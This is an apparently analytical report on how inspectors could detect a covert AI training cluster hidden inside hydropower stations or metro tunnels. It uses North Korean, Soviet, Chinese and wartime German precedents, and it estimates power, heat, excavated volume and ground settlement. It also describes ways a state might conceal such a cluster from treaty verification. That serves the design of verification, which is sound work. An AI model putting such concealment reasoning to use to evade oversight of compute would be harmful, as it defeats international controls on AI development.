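An inspection after the fact would be less effective for the case in the last row. *Presentations by David Albright* recounts that IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at Yongbyon's reprocessing building in the early 1990s and concluded from the traces that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Servers leave no comparable residue. Bolt holes, cut pipes and oversized cable trays would show that something had been there, but the host could say they were for pumps or workshops.

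The pipes and power supply leading to an empty hall are therefore more informative than the hall. The dams, pipeline and substation at Kumchang-ni raised suspicion of a reactor, but they would also suggest a data centre. Their capacity might help to distinguish the two. The Yongbyon reactor is designed to produce 25 MW of heat for 5 MW of electricity. At that ratio, a reactor generating 200 MW of electricity would shed about 800 MW of heat, more than five times as much as the reference cluster. If the reported 200 MW referred only to heat, the reactor and the cluster would shed similar amounts. A single pipe 1.5 metres across could carry the cluster's cooling water. An inspector who found such a pipe, or a 150 MW substation, at the mouth of a supposed food store would have good grounds for further questions even if nothing were installed inside.

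Some of this evidence disappears with time, so inspectors would need old images as well as a new visit. 38 North's *Underground Areas Identified at the Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2019) reports two more tunnel complexes at Yongbyon. Their spoil heaps had become far less obvious over the years, and the builders had later camouflaged the complexes.

The timing of visits matters at least as much as their thoroughness. Rubin told reporters that seeing the site was informative and that the prospect of yearly visits would deter North Korea from misusing it. Yearly visits are frequent enough to catch the construction of a reactor, because builders would need years to enlarge the tunnels, pour the foundations and assemble the core. Lefdal's operator, by contrast, builds a data hall in 9 to 16 months. A state that started work the day after an inspection and fitted out all its halls in parallel in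 nine months could run a cluster for three months before the next inspection. At full speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform nearly 10²⁷ operations in that time, far above most proposed ceilings on a single training run.

Visits every few months would probably find the fit-out half done, when transformers and pipework are hardest to explain. Cameras at the portals and a sealed meter on the power supply would be cheaper and would cover the gaps between visits. All of these measures need access that survives political disputes. The right to return to Kumchang-ni came from a bilateral deal, and relations broke down when the Agreed Framework collapsed at the end of 2002.

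## Underground hydropower stations

The dams near Kumchang-ni made analysts suspect a reactor, because a reactor needs cooling water. An underground hydropower station would have explained the dams, the tunnels and the substation, and it would also explain most signs of a hidden cluster. To build one, engineers dig caverns tens of metres wide inside a mountain, lead a river through them and run heavy transmission lines to the site, often in a remote valley. A cluster beside the turbines could draw its power through cables inside the rock and release its heat into the water already flowing through the tunnels.

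The cluster would still leave the station exporting less electricity than the water should produce, and it would slightly warm the water flowing out. An inspector can measure both effects.

### Baihetan: 25 million cubic metres of rock

Baihetan, on the Jinsha River in south-western China, is the world's second-largest hydropower station. It has 16 generators of 1,000 MW each, eight inside each bank. *The Baihetan Hydropower Station Project in Jinsha River* (Zhang, 2024) reports 364 caverns in the system that carries the water and generates the power, with a total excavated volume of 25 million cubic metres. *Key technical innovations in the construction of Baihetan Hydropower Station Project* (Wang and Zhang, 2023) reports more than 400 tunnels and shafts, including those used only for construction, with a combined length of about 217 kilometres.

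Each of Baihetan's two main halls is 438 metres long, 34 metres wide and 88.7 metres high. A box of that size has a volume of 1.3 million cubic metres, more than two and a half times that of the whole reference cluster. The cluster's computer halls might be ten rooms, each 100 metres long and 20 metres wide. With their access tunnels and plant, they would add 2 per cent to Baihetan's excavation.

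The extra digging would not take long either. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the underground works took about four years. That is an average of 17,000 cubic metres a day, so the same crews could dig the reference cluster in about a month. The project's largest spoil dump can hold about 40 million cubic metres. The cluster's 750,000 cubic metres of loose rock would fill less than 2 per cent of it, and nobody can measure a heap that precisely from a satellite.

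Published dimensions would not close the gap, because they can contain errors. Baihetan has eight surge chambers, tall shafts that absorb pressure swings when turbines start or stop. In an engineering paper, Wang and Zhang give their radius as 43 to 48 metres. Power Magazine gives 42 to 48 metres as the diameter, which agrees with Zhang and is almost certainly right, so the radius figure is probably an innocent mistake. An analyst who used it would overestimate the chambers' total volume by 4 to 5.5 million cubic metres, equivalent to 8 to 11 reference clusters.

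The layout is a better test. Every large cavern in a hydropower station is used either to handle the water or to get the electricity out. Baihetan's main halls have about 55 metres of length per turbine, including the auxiliary rooms, so a hall much longer than its turbines need would require an explanation. Extra halls would also be hard to fit beside the main ones, because the rock at Baihetan is under high stress. Zhang reports that the designers left 60.65 metres of rock between each main hall and the transformer cavern. A cluster's halls would probably form a separate group with their own access tunnel, so an inspector could look for a tunnel that leads away from the water.

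A real station also has records going back many years. Zhang dates the preliminary work at Baihetan to the 1950s and the start of construction preparations to October 2010. Wang and Zhang report that geologists drilled 4,500 exploratory holes totalling 200 kilometres and dug 440 exploratory adits totalling 55 kilometres. An inspector could ask for these records, as at a mine. But the adits make a lone portal harder to interpret, because short dead-end tunnels are normal at such a site.

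### Snowy 2.0: what an excavation figure leaves out

Snowy 2.0, in the mountains of New South Wales, Australia, is a *pumped-storage* station. It will use cheap electricity to pump water uphill and let it run back through the turbines when electricity is expensive. Its tunnels will connect two existing reservoirs about 700 metres apart in height. According to pv magazine Australia's *Snowy Hydro adds fourth tunnel borer* (2026), the station will generate 2,200 MW and store about 350,000 MWh, enough for six and a half days at full power.

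The main cavern measures 251 by 22 by 50 metres, according to *Engenheiros estão cavando duas cavernas gigantes a 800 metros de profundidade* (2026), from the Brazilian news site UAI Notícias. This fits *Power station excavation* (2024), in which the station's owner, Snowy Hydro, describes the two main caverns as about one and a half times as long as the Melbourne Cricket Ground and as high as a 20-storey building. At those dimensions, the main cavern's volume would be about 276,000 cubic metres, a little more than that of the reference cluster's computer halls.

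The total volume excavated is less clear. In February, Pump Industry (2026) reported that crews had excavated more than 733,000 cubic metres underground, and UAI Notícias gives over 800,000 for the whole project. Neither figure can include all the tunnels. Snowy Hydro's chief executive, Dennis Barnes, told a Senate committee in May that about 27 kilometres of tunnel would connect the reservoirs, according to Monaro Post's *Revised Snowy 2.0 costs still unknown*. At a diameter of 11 metres, that is about 2.6 million cubic metres, of which the finished 6-kilometre tunnel below the power station accounts for 570,000. The smaller figures probably cover only the caverns and other blasted works.

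An inspector who compared the spoil heaps with the published figure of 733,000 would find far too much rock even at a site with no covert excavation. In October Barnes gave a figure of 40 kilometres of tunnels, presumably because he was now including access tunnels. The host has to say which openings such a figure covers before anyone uses it to judge a spoil heap.

| | Baihetan | Snowy 2.0 | Reference cluster |
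|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 16,000 MW generated | 2,200 MW generated; also draws power to pump | 150 MW drawn |
| Largest hall | 438 × 34 × 88.7 m (two) | 251 × 22 × 50 m | 10 m high |
| Underground excavation | 25 million m³ | about 3.4 million m³ (estimate) | 500,000 m³ |
| Reference cluster as a share of the excavation | 2% | 15% | |
| Reference cluster as a share of the station's capacity | 0.9% | 7% | |

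The cluster would be easier to find at Snowy 2.0, where it would add 15 per cent to the excavation. A 1 GW cluster would require digging out about 3.3 million cubic metres, which would nearly double the excavation there but add only 13 per cent at Baihetan.

Delays and rising costs would be weak evidence of a hidden purpose. In 2017 the Australian government expected Snowy 2.0 to cost 2 billion Australian dollars and to open in 2021. In February 2026 Snowy Hydro still expected to finish by the end of 2028, at a cost that pv magazine Australia put at more than 12 billion. Eight months later the estimate had risen to as much as 25 billion and the date had slipped to the end of 2029 (Hannam, 2026, *"Very disappointing": Snowy confirms pumped hydro costs double again*). One boring machine had already been stuck for almost a year. Barnes said that the project had advanced by only about 0.2 per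 cent a month in 2023 (Otago Daily Times, *Aussie pumped hydro project could cost 12 times more than first planned*). Australia's parliament and press have followed the project closely, and its problems can be explained without a secret cluster.

### The missing electricity

The power of a hydropower station follows from a short formula:

P = ρgQHη

Here ρ is the density of water (1,000 kilograms per cubic metre), g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared), Q is the flow, H is the *head* (the height through which the water falls) and η is the efficiency of the whole station. A flow of 1,000 cubic metres a second, a head of 200 metres and an efficiency of 90 per cent give 1.77 GW. The flow in this example is close to that at Baihetan, where two generators share a tunnel that carries 1,095 cubic metres a second.

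A cluster that drew 150 MW inside the mountain would take 8.5 per cent of the station's output, or 1.3 terawatt-hours a year, and use the energy of 85 cubic metres of water a second. An observer who knew the flow and the head, but saw only the electricity leaving the site, would conclude that the station was 82 per cent efficient instead of 90.

The same load is much less conspicuous against the output of Baihetan as a whole. Wang and Zhang give the station's average annual output as 62.4 terawatt-hours, or an average of 7.1 GW, of which the cluster would take 2.1 per cent. Baihetan's turbines reach a peak efficiency of 96.67 per cent, and a loss of two percentage points could pass for wear or for running the machines away from their best setting. Annual output alone would not reveal the load, because river flow varies from year to year.

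Whether an inspector would notice depends on how accurate the measurements are. In one assumed case, the inspector relies on a river gauge accurate to 5 per cent and knows the efficiency to 2 per cent, the head to 1 per cent and the delivered electricity to 0.5 per cent. If these errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 5.5 per cent. If the host instead allows flow meters in the tunnels and a proper efficiency test, the errors might fall to 1 per cent for flow, 1 per cent for efficiency, 0.5 per cent for head and 0.2 per cent for electricity, or 1.5 per cent combined.

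| Case | Expected output | 150 MW as a share | Error with a river gauge | Error with meters in the tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m³/s falling 200 m | 353 MW | 42% | 19 MW | 5 MW |
| 1,000 m³/s falling 200 m | 1,766 MW | 8.5% | 97 MW | 27 MW |
| Baihetan, yearly average | 7,128 MW | 2.1% | 390 MW | 110 MW |

At 1,000 cubic metres a second, a river gauge would show a gap only one and a half times the measurement error, which would justify asking questions but not drawing a conclusion. Meters in the tunnels would settle the question. At Baihetan, even the good instruments leave a gap barely larger than the error. A 1 GW cluster would be easier to detect there because it would take 14 per cent of the station's average output.

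Averaging over a year removes random errors, but a gauge that reads 3 per cent high in January probably reads 3 per cent high in June. A better approach relies on the cluster's load being constant while the river's flow varies. The inspector plots the delivered power for each hour against flow multiplied by head. At a station with no hidden load, the points should lie close to a straight line through zero. A wrong gauge or a worn turbine changes the slope of the line, whereas a constant hidden load of 150 MW shifts the whole line down by 150 MW.

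Some innocent causes also produce a shift. The station uses a little power for its own pumps, lights and ventilation, and water may leak past the gates. Turbines are less efficient at part load, which bends the line near the bottom, though a station with 16 units can stop some of them and run the rest near peak efficiency. None of these would easily reach 150 MW. The test needs hourly data over a wide range of flows, and a dry season is the best time to collect them.

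Reservoir levels can supply part of the data. On a reservoir with a surface of 200 square kilometres, a level error of 1 centimetre is 2 million cubic metres of water, or about 1 GWh at a head of 200 metres. The reference cluster uses that much in six and a half hours, so the error hardly matters over a month. Baihetan's normal level is 825 metres above sea level and its flood-season limit is 785 metres, so the operator has to lower the reservoir before the floods. While the level falls and little water flows in from upstream, the drop gives a better estimate of the flow than a river gauge does. Satellite radar measures water levels less exactly, perhaps to 10 centimetres on a large reservoir, but it does not depend on the host.

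The inspector also needs to know the inflow, the water that goes over the spillways, and the electricity that leaves the station. Baihetan lies between two other large stations on the same river, Wudongde upstream and Xiluodu downstream, which provide two more readings of nearly the same water. Where a river crosses a border, the downstream country normally has its own gauges. Sensors of the kind that Happer and colleagues rated promising in 1999 could be placed near the transmission lines to check the host's electricity meters. They would have to cover every line and any factory that the host says it supplies directly.

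### How much the river warms

Warming a kilogram of water by 1°C takes about 4,190 joules, so the cluster's 150 MW of heat warms a flow of 1,000 cubic metres a second by 0.036°C, too little for any satellite to detect. The station's own losses warm the water more, by 0.047°C if 10 per cent of the energy of a 200-metre fall heats the water.

| Flow (m³/s) | Power from a 200 m fall | Warming from 150 MW | Warming from 1 GW |
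|---|---|---|---|
| 8,760 (Baihetan at full output) | about 16 GW | 0.004°C | 0.03°C |
| 1,000 | 1.77 GW | 0.04°C | 0.24°C |
| 100 | 177 MW | 0.36°C | 2.4°C* |
| 10 | 18 MW | 3.6°C* | 24°C* |

The cases with an asterisk need more electricity than the flow can generate. A cluster that runs only on the station's own power cannot add more heat to the water than the electricity that water generated. For a 200-metre fall, this warms the water by at most 0.42°C, whatever the cluster's size or the flow rate. Greater warming would mean that the site was importing or storing power.

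Sunshine can also change a reservoir's temperature by well over half a degree. If the surface gains a net 100 watts per square metre, a reservoir of 200 square kilometres absorbs 20 GW, more than 130 times the heat of the reference cluster. Water drawn from deep in a reservoir can naturally differ in temperature from the river downstream by several degrees.

Thermometers inside the station would work much better. Engineers already measure the efficiency of high-head turbines by comparing the water's temperature before and after the turbines, to about a thousandth of a degree. With such instruments at the intake and at the end of the tailrace, the tunnel that carries water away from the turbines, an inspector might detect an extra 0.04°C. The inspector would need the host's consent and a period of steady flow.

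The cooling equipment might not attract attention. The cluster would need about 3.7 cubic metres of cooling water a second, 0.3 per cent of what one of Baihetan's shared tunnels carries. Large generators lose around 1 per cent of their output as heat, so Baihetan already has to remove about 160 MW from its machines at full power. Snowy 2.0 would have to remove only about 22 MW, so a second cooling system seven times as large would be hard to justify there.

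### Why pumping does not look like a data centre

Unlike an ordinary hydropower station, a pumped storage station has a reason to import power. An inflow of 150 MW would arouse suspicion on a line that normally carries electricity away from the mountain. At Snowy 2.0, engineers expect to draw around 2,000 MW whenever power is cheap, so the line's capacity would not help an inspector detect covert power use.

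The timing of its power use can reveal a cluster hidden at a pumped-storage station. The station takes in electricity for some hours, returns it in others and stands idle when the price is neither low nor high, but the cluster draws the same power throughout. The site would import 150 MW more than expected during pumping and export 150 MW less than expected during generation, and both differences are easy to miss beside 2,200 MW. In the idle hours, the station would have little power flow of its own to mask the cluster's draw.

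The station should be idle for more than a third of the year, though it would have less idle time if it often ran at part load. Otago Daily Times' *Aussie hydro project tunnel-borer stuck again* reports that the owner expects to generate 5.3 terawatt-hours in an average year, which takes 2,400 hours at full power. If the round trip is 75 per cent efficient, a typical value, the pumps need 7.1 terawatt-hours, or about 3,200 hours at the same power.

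Operators sometimes keep the machines spinning without water to steady the grid's voltage, which draws perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of their rated power, or 20 to 45 MW here. An inspector would have to allow for that, but it would not explain a steady 150 MW through nights, weekends and maintenance shutdowns.

The yearly totals provide a second check. Without the reference cluster, Snowy 2.0 would lose 1.8 terawatt-hours a year in pumping and generating. The cluster would add 1.3, lowering the apparent round-trip efficiency from 75 to 63 per cent. Rain that flows into the upper reservoir raises the apparent efficiency, and evaporation or water released for other uses lowers it, so the inspector also needs the levels of both reservoirs to correct for these effects. At a site where most of the water cycles between the reservoirs, the corrections are likely to be much smaller than the 12-point drop.

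Heat is easier to detect here too, because no river carries it away when the station is idle. In one idle day the cluster would release enough heat to warm 3 million cubic metres of still water by 1°C. Warm water tends to rise to the surface, where an infrared camera can detect it. The best time to look at the outfall is after several days without pumping or generation.

In Australia, outsiders could do much of this work, because the market operator publishes the output of large power stations every five minutes. A state that owned both the station and the grid could keep the same data secret, but a treaty could require it to include the data in its declaration.

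### Éperlecques: a bunker called a power station

There seems to be no documented case of a hydropower station serving as cover for a military excavation. Libya's explanation for Tarhunah involved a water pipeline. The nearest example involving a power station, though not a close match, is a German bunker from the Second World War in the forest of Éperlecques in northern France.

In March 1943 the Germans began building a site where they meant to store, prepare and launch V-2 rockets and make the liquid oxygen that the rockets burned with their fuel. They codenamed the project Kraftwerk Nord West, "Power Station North-West". According to Subterranea Britannica, a British society that studies underground sites, local people believed that a large power station was being built, though the society does not say who told them. Other rocket and flying-bomb sites in the region were codenamed as a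 gravel works (at Wizernes) and a waterworks (near Desvres), so the label may have been a routine wartime precaution that happened to mislead the neighbours.

The bunker was also mostly above ground. The French heritage record, patrimoine.bzh's *Kraftwerk Nord West (KNW)* (2005), gives its size as 75 by 40 metres and 33 metres high, with 22 metres of the height above ground. The hole would therefore have been about 33,000 cubic metres, 7 per cent of the reference cluster.

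The cover story had an obvious flaw because a power station supplies electricity, while this site drew it from the grid through a high-voltage line. The planned oxygen plant would have needed a great deal of power. The name was not entirely false, since the complex included a small generating plant for its own use. The first thing to ask about a hydropower station with a cluster inside would also be which way the power flows.

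Allied reconnaissance aircraft photographed the works in May 1943, but analysts could not tell what they were for. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, argued that anything worth so much trouble to build was worth destroying. On 27 August, 187 American bombers wrecked the northern part while the concrete was still fresh. Wartime commanders could act on suspicion without judging whether the label was true, but a treaty inspector has to show what a site is for.

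Investigators with full access to the bunker still misidentified its purpose. The Germans had ordered the oxygen machinery removed in July 1944, two months before Canadian troops captured the site. A British technical mission under Colonel T.R.B. Sanders then examined it and reported in March 1945 that it had been meant to produce hydrogen peroxide, another rocket propellant, and had no offensive role. Both conclusions were wrong, and Sanders had based the first on some large aluminium tanks that the Germans had left behind.

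According to the heritage record, Hitler ordered work on the bunker to continue as a decoy on 18 July 1944, after bombing had made it useless. Inspectors with only a few challenge inspections would have to consider that a conspicuous building site might also be a decoy.

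## Moscow and Beijing: metros built with military purposes

Metros, unlike hydropower stations, have been documented as cover for military works. The Soviet and Chinese governments both built such works into their capitals' metros. In Moscow, secret shelters and at least one secret line lay beside and below the public metro. In Beijing, planners gave the subway itself a military purpose and at first restricted who could ride it.

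### The Pentagon's account of Moscow

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Underground Shelters Built for Soviet Leaders*, the US defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, gave the first extensive public account of the Moscow works in 1988. He said the Soviet Union had spent 40 years building bunkers, some of them hundreds of metres deep, where its leaders could survive for months and direct a nuclear war. A "secret" subway line led to Vnukovo airfield, 17 miles (27 kilometres) south-west of the city. Carlucci was using the bunkers to argue that Soviet talk of restraint was insincere, so he had a reason to stress their size.

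Three years later the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military forces in transition* (1991), the renamed successor to its annual *Soviet Military Power*, printed a diagram of the network over a map of Moscow. It put the shelters 200 to 300 metres down, with room for an estimated 10,000 people, and said only that the special line "possibly" ran to the airport. At least part of the American account came from the Soviet press, which the report cited for an enormous leadership bunker next to Moscow State University.

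Later writers have made the evidence look broader than it is. In *The Mineshaft Gap*, Lewis attributes information about the university bunker to a "leaked" Defense Intelligence Agency report, but his notes cite the Pentagon's public 1991 edition. He also reports that the line continues to bunkers near Voronovo and Sharapovo, outside the city, citing a 1971 study of aerial or satellite photographs. Such photographs can show entrances and support buildings, but not a railway deep underground.

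Even the location of the Voronovo bunker is uncertain. *Voronovo*, a page on the website GlobalSecurity.org, puts it about 45 miles south of Moscow, based on one 1997 newspaper story. The page's coordinates are about 34 miles from the Kremlin, and the page warns that the place name is common in the region.

### What Russian records and witnesses add

The secret railway's popular name, Metro-2, dates from the early 1990s, when the novelist Vladimir Gonik published a thriller set in a Moscow bunker. Gonik had worked as a doctor in a Defence Ministry clinic and said he had collected the information there. He also admitted deliberately misrepresenting some of it.

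The best evidence comes from declassified Soviet documents. Meduza's *An open secret* (2023) describes the work of Dmitry Yurkov, a historian who used them to reconstruct underground Moscow up to the 1960s. The documents indicate that by the late 1960s one deep single-track line ran from the Kremlin to the area behind the university. They also describe shelters under the Kremlin, the General Staff and KGB headquarters.

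Former officials broadly agree that Moscow had secret tunnels, but disagree about their extent. Vladimir Shevchenko, a former adviser to three presidents, said in 2004 that reports of them were greatly exaggerated and that a single-track line from the Kremlin to Stalin's dacha was no longer in use. Mikhail Poltoranin, a minister under Boris Yeltsin, described an extensive network in 2008, with branches to the suburbs and a command centre for nuclear war. Dmitry Gayev, a former head of the Moscow Metro, said he would be surprised if secret tunnels did not exist. Shevchenko and Poltoranin were in a position to know, but neither produced documents.

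The evidence for claims about the years after 1970 is much weaker because the documents stop there. Time's *Moscow Underground* cites historians, former officials and underground explorers as saying that three secret lines existed by the 1980s. In Time's *Moscow's Secret Plans*, a KGB officer who claimed to have helped build the bunker at Ramenki, near the university, described 500 acres with room for 120,000 people. If the 500 acres were floor space with 3-metre ceilings, the bunker's volume would be about 6 million cubic metres, or 12 times the volume of the reference cluster. In The Moscow Times' *Diggers Plumb Moscow's Cavernous Depths*, an explorer said that Stalin had built an underground highway wide enough for tanks and planes. No public document supports the Ramenki figures or the highway.

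There was certainly some kind of bunker under the university. In 1997 Nikolayev and Danilov filmed corridors strewn with wrecked equipment and chemicals for a Russian television report, *Abandoned Moscow University Bunkers Shown*. They dated the bunker to 1949, but the documents date the deep complex nearby to 1956–63, so they may have filmed an older shelter.

Russian secrecy does not settle the matter either. In February 2022 the state censor asked YouTube to block one of Yurkov's lectures, citing a court ruling that it disclosed state secrets. The censor then refused to send the ruling because the proceedings were also secret. The lecture covered nine sites, and Meduza could not determine which ones the court meant.

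### What the public metro contributed

Crews building a deep metro first dig a vertical working shaft, often to one side of the planned line. They dig a short passage from the bottom of the shaft to the route, then tunnel in both directions and hoist the spoil up the shaft. Trucks carry it through the city to a dump. Crews can start a secret tunnel from the same shaft by digging another short passage. An observer on the street would see the same fence, hoist and trucks. The shaft can stay in use afterwards for ventilation.

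According to *Lubyansky facility No. 201 NKVD-MVD-KGB* (Yurkov, 2019), Soviet planners approved a deep shelter in 1941 for 1,000 people from the security police, to be dug through metro shaft No. 17, but the German invasion stopped the project. The police already had a shallow two-storey shelter, with a ventilation outlet disguised as a fountain in a nearby park. By 1953 that shelter was too weak for nuclear war. Engineers proposed connecting it to a metro line that ran past at a depth of 32 metres, which would give the police a stronger refuge and a way out.

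The secret line began partly as a civil project. In the 1950s metro engineers needed to extend a line south-west across the Moskva river. They chose a shallow line with a bridge, backed up by a deep single-track tunnel that could shelter civilians in wartime and store trains at night. The Defence Ministry was building its own complex behind the university and connected it to this tunnel at a depth of 189 metres. It later handed over one of its shafts for work on the metro's air-supply tunnel. In the late 1960s the KGB took over the single-track tunnel and the air tunnel, which by then had rails.

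An inspector who asked about the single-track tunnel in 1957 could have received an accurate answer that was out of date by 1967. The start of the tunnel still appears as a branch on ordinary metro track maps.

Some secret sites also had civilian cover at street level. PIR Center's *A tour was held of Bunker 703* (2026) describes a former Foreign Ministry archive, 43 metres down, which began as a metro air-filtering station. The building above it was supposedly a restoration workshop, but no workers ever came. According to The Moscow Times' *Underground Marvels*, the entrance to a communications bunker at Taganskaya station was in a plain 19th-century house. The bunker has about 7,000 square metres of floor, roughly a third of what the reference cluster needs. Its builders used metro tunnelling methods and supplied it through a tunnel from the station. In both places, traffic at the door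 would have been a better clue than the building. A workshop with no deliveries is suspicious, but a house above a busy station can receive people and supplies from below.

Blast doors and air filters in Moscow's public metro would not have been suspicious, because Soviet planners openly treated the metro as a shelter. Yurkov (2019), in *The Metropolitan as a refuge, 1953*, gives its planned shelter capacity in the mid-1950s as 822,000 people, about 18 per cent of the city's population.

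Secret construction in Moscow could be slow even though the city had a metro. According to *Construction of a special facility in Zaryadye in the 1950s* (Yurkov, 2019), a declassified document on the "secret metro" at Zaryadye, next to the Kremlin, describes slow progress and periods when work stopped.

### Beijing's subway

Chinese accounts openly describe the military purpose of Beijing's subway. City planners proposed it in 1953, and Soviet engineers advised on the early designs. Premier Zhou Enlai is widely reported to have said that Beijing needed the subway for war and could have solved its transport problem with 200 buses. The official guideline was to meet military needs first while also serving city traffic.

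Mao Zedong approved the plan for the Beijing metro in February 1965, and a committee led by General Yang Yong, commander of the Beijing military region, directed the work. The army's railway corps began digging that July. The route ran from the main railway station towards the Western Hills, where the army had bases and the leadership could take refuge. Planners had considered deep tunnels like Moscow's, but they chose a shallow line with a strengthened roof because Beijing stands on loose, wet ground. Crews dug a trench, built the tunnel in it and covered it over. Along part of the route they demolished the old city wall to make room.

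Trains began trial runs in October 1969. After a fatal fire that November, Zhou put the army in charge of the line. Passenger service started in January 1971, but riders needed a letter from their employer until the end of 1972. The subway did not formally open until 1981, and the army's involvement continued for years.

Two stations at the western end of Beijing's Line 1 stayed closed to the public for decades. Their existence was easy to infer from the station list, because the first public station in the west was number 103, which implied a 101 and a 102.

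It is less clear whether leaders had their own tunnels. Outsiders have long described passages between the Zhongnanhai leadership compound, the Great Hall of the People and the Western Hills. Richelson (2012), in *Underground Facilities*, quotes an intelligence official who told the New York Times during the Tiananmen protests of June 1989 that all the top leaders had "gone underground to their bunkers". That supports the existence of bunkers but not of a railway. Recent reports of a large military complex south-west of the city, sometimes called Beijing Military City, do not establish that a railway exists either.

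China had the engineers for such work. Richelson describes Project 816, a plutonium plant that China began digging near Chongqing in 1966 and abandoned in 1982. Its floor area is 104,000 square metres, about five times that of the reference cluster.

### Beijing's civil-defence tunnels

Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in March 1969, and the Chinese government told city residents to prepare for war. Mao's slogan was to dig tunnels deep and store grain everywhere. In Beijing, hundreds of thousands of people, including schoolchildren, dug shelters under shops, schools and courtyards, mostly with hand tools. The tunnels are usually 8 to 18 metres below the street.

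Popular accounts give the size of this "underground city" as 85 square kilometres, with 30 kilometres of tunnel. The 85 square kilometres is probably the area of the city under which the tunnels are scattered. It cannot be floor space, because at a height of 2 metres the volume would be 170 million cubic metres, almost seven times the underground excavation at the Baihetan hydropower station.

The figure of 30 kilometres is probably too low for the whole system. A tunnel of that length, 2 metres high and 2 metres wide, would have a volume of 120,000 cubic metres, or less than half a cubic metre for each of the 300,000 people usually said to have dug the system. The figure may cover only one connected section.

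These tunnels would be a poor place for a computing cluster because they are too narrow for server racks and cooling pipes. They were built in a mass public campaign, so they had no cover story. Many later became shops, hostels and storerooms. They are useful as cover because they make new underground work look ordinary. Since 1997 Chinese law has also required builders of urban underground railways to take civil air defence into account, so every recent Chinese metro is to some extent a dual-use excavation, and any blast doors an inspector found in one would be there to comply with the law.

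### How much extra rock a metro can hide

An ordinary metro line has two running tunnels. At a diameter of 6 metres, they have a combined cross-section of 2 × π × 3², or about 57 square metres, so each kilometre of line yields about 57,000 cubic metres of spoil. The reference cluster's 500,000 cubic metres equals the spoil from about 9 kilometres of line.

| Works | Dimensions assumed | Volume (m³) | Compared with the reference cluster |
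|---|---|---|---|
| Secret line, Kremlin to Ramenki | 10 km, one 6 m tunnel | 280,000 | 0.6 times |
| Alleged secret line to Vnukovo | 27 km, one 6 m tunnel | 760,000 | 1.5 times |
| Beijing's first subway line | 23 km trench, 12 × 12 m | 3.3 million | 6.6 times |
| Whole Moscow Metro today | 542 km, two 6 m tunnels | 31 million | 62 times |

The Moscow total overstates the running tunnels, because some lines are on the surface, but it leaves out the stations. Beijing has built faster in recent years. Its network grew from 54 kilometres in 2001 to more than 800, or roughly 34 kilometres a year. If half of the added length was in twin tunnels, crews removed almost a million cubic metres a year, not counting stations. The reference cluster would equal about six months of that excavation.

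Digging speed would not expose it either. Sepp (2000) claims in *Deeply Buried Facilities*, a US Air Force study, that machines can bore a 6-metre tunnel at 200 metres a day. At that rate, one machine would remove the cluster's volume in 88 days. An average of 10 metres a day is more realistic under a city, but 20 machines at that pace would also take 88 days, and a large programme may have that many.

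It would be difficult to put so much space in one place. A typical station excavation might be 200 metres long, 20 metres wide and 20 metres deep, or 80,000 cubic metres. The cluster would need the volume of six such stations, preferably together. If its computer halls were spread along running tunnels with a usable floor 4 metres wide, they would stretch for 5 kilometres. An inspector can use a station's plan to see how much space the trains, passengers and machinery need, then compare that with the spoil from its shaft. An extra 500,000 cubic metres would be obvious there, but not in the total for the whole city.

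Excavation volumes also help test rumours. Ukrainska Pravda (2022) repeats a claim that Metro-2 connects the Kremlin with bunkers as far away as Kaluga, about 160 kilometres from Moscow. A single tunnel of that length would have produced 4.5 million cubic metres of rock and soil, and anyone making the claim would have to explain where it went.

### Ground settlement

A long access tunnel makes the halls hard to locate from the entrance. Sepp calculates that an 8,000-foot (2.4-kilometre) tunnel could lead to a site anywhere within about 4,600 acres (19 square kilometres). Sinking of the ground above can narrow the search, because soil and rock move slightly into any new opening.

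For a long tunnel in clay, engineers estimate the greatest settlement with a simple formula:

S = V / (i√(2π))

Here V is the volume of ground lost per metre of tunnel, often about 1 per cent of the tunnel's cross-section with modern machines, and i describes how wide the sunken strip is. It is roughly half the depth to the tunnel's centre. For a tunnel 6 metres in diameter at a depth of 30 metres, V is about 0.28 cubic metres per metre and i is 15 metres, so the surface sinks by about 7.5 millimetres.

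The table compares this with ten halls side by side, each 100 metres long, 20 metres wide and 10 metres high, with their centres 40 metres apart. The hall figures are for the combined settlement from all ten and allow for their limited length. In strong rock the ground loss might be about a tenth as large.

| Depth | One 6 m tunnel, 1% loss | Ten halls, 1% loss | Ten halls, 0.1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
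| 30 m | 7.5 mm | 56 mm | 6 mm |
| 60 m | 3.8 mm | 45 mm | 5 mm |
| 190 m | 1.2 mm | 19 mm | 2 mm |

Radar satellites measure changes in their distance from the ground by comparing images from repeated passes. They work better in cities than in countryside because buildings reflect the signal steadily, and with many images analysts can measure movements of a few millimetres a year. A metro line leaves a narrow sunken strip along its published route. A group of halls in soft ground would leave a broad bowl several times deeper than that strip, which would be suspicious if the plans showed nothing there. In hard rock, or at the depth of the bunker behind Moscow State University, the movement could be too small to distinguish from noise.

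Cities also sink for other reasons. Pumping groundwater lowered parts of eastern Beijing by more than 10 centimetres a year at its worst, which would hide the settlement caused by digging a deep hall. Builders also pump water out of station sites, which causes a wide bowl of settlement. Timing can help distinguish digging from regional sinking, since settlement from digging appears within weeks or months as the crews advance, whereas regional sinking continues for years.

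The builders' measurements may be better than the satellite's. Metro contractors normally fix survey points to nearby buildings so that they can stop digging before walls crack, and owners and insurers may hold copies of the readings. An inspector could ask for these and for the predictions engineers made beforehand. Civil satellite radar archives go back only to the early 1990s, so inspectors cannot use them to check Cold War construction in either city.

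### Power, heat and people in a city

The reference cluster would use 1.3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly as much as the whole London Underground. But a metro draws its power through many substations along its lines, each supplying perhaps a few megawatts, so adding 150 MW at one station would require a supply many times larger than its neighbours'. The cluster's load would also stay flat at night, when most metros stop running trains for several hours. An inspector would need hourly readings for each substation to detect this, because a large city consumes several gigawatts and the cluster would not stand out in the total.

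Removing 150 MW of heat by air would take 54 to 72 of the largest intakes that Soviet engineers designed for Moscow's shelters, each of which handled 600,000 to 800,000 cubic metres an hour. Rooftop cooling towers on a large building are more plausible, though towers of that capacity would be conspicuous on an office block or a station.

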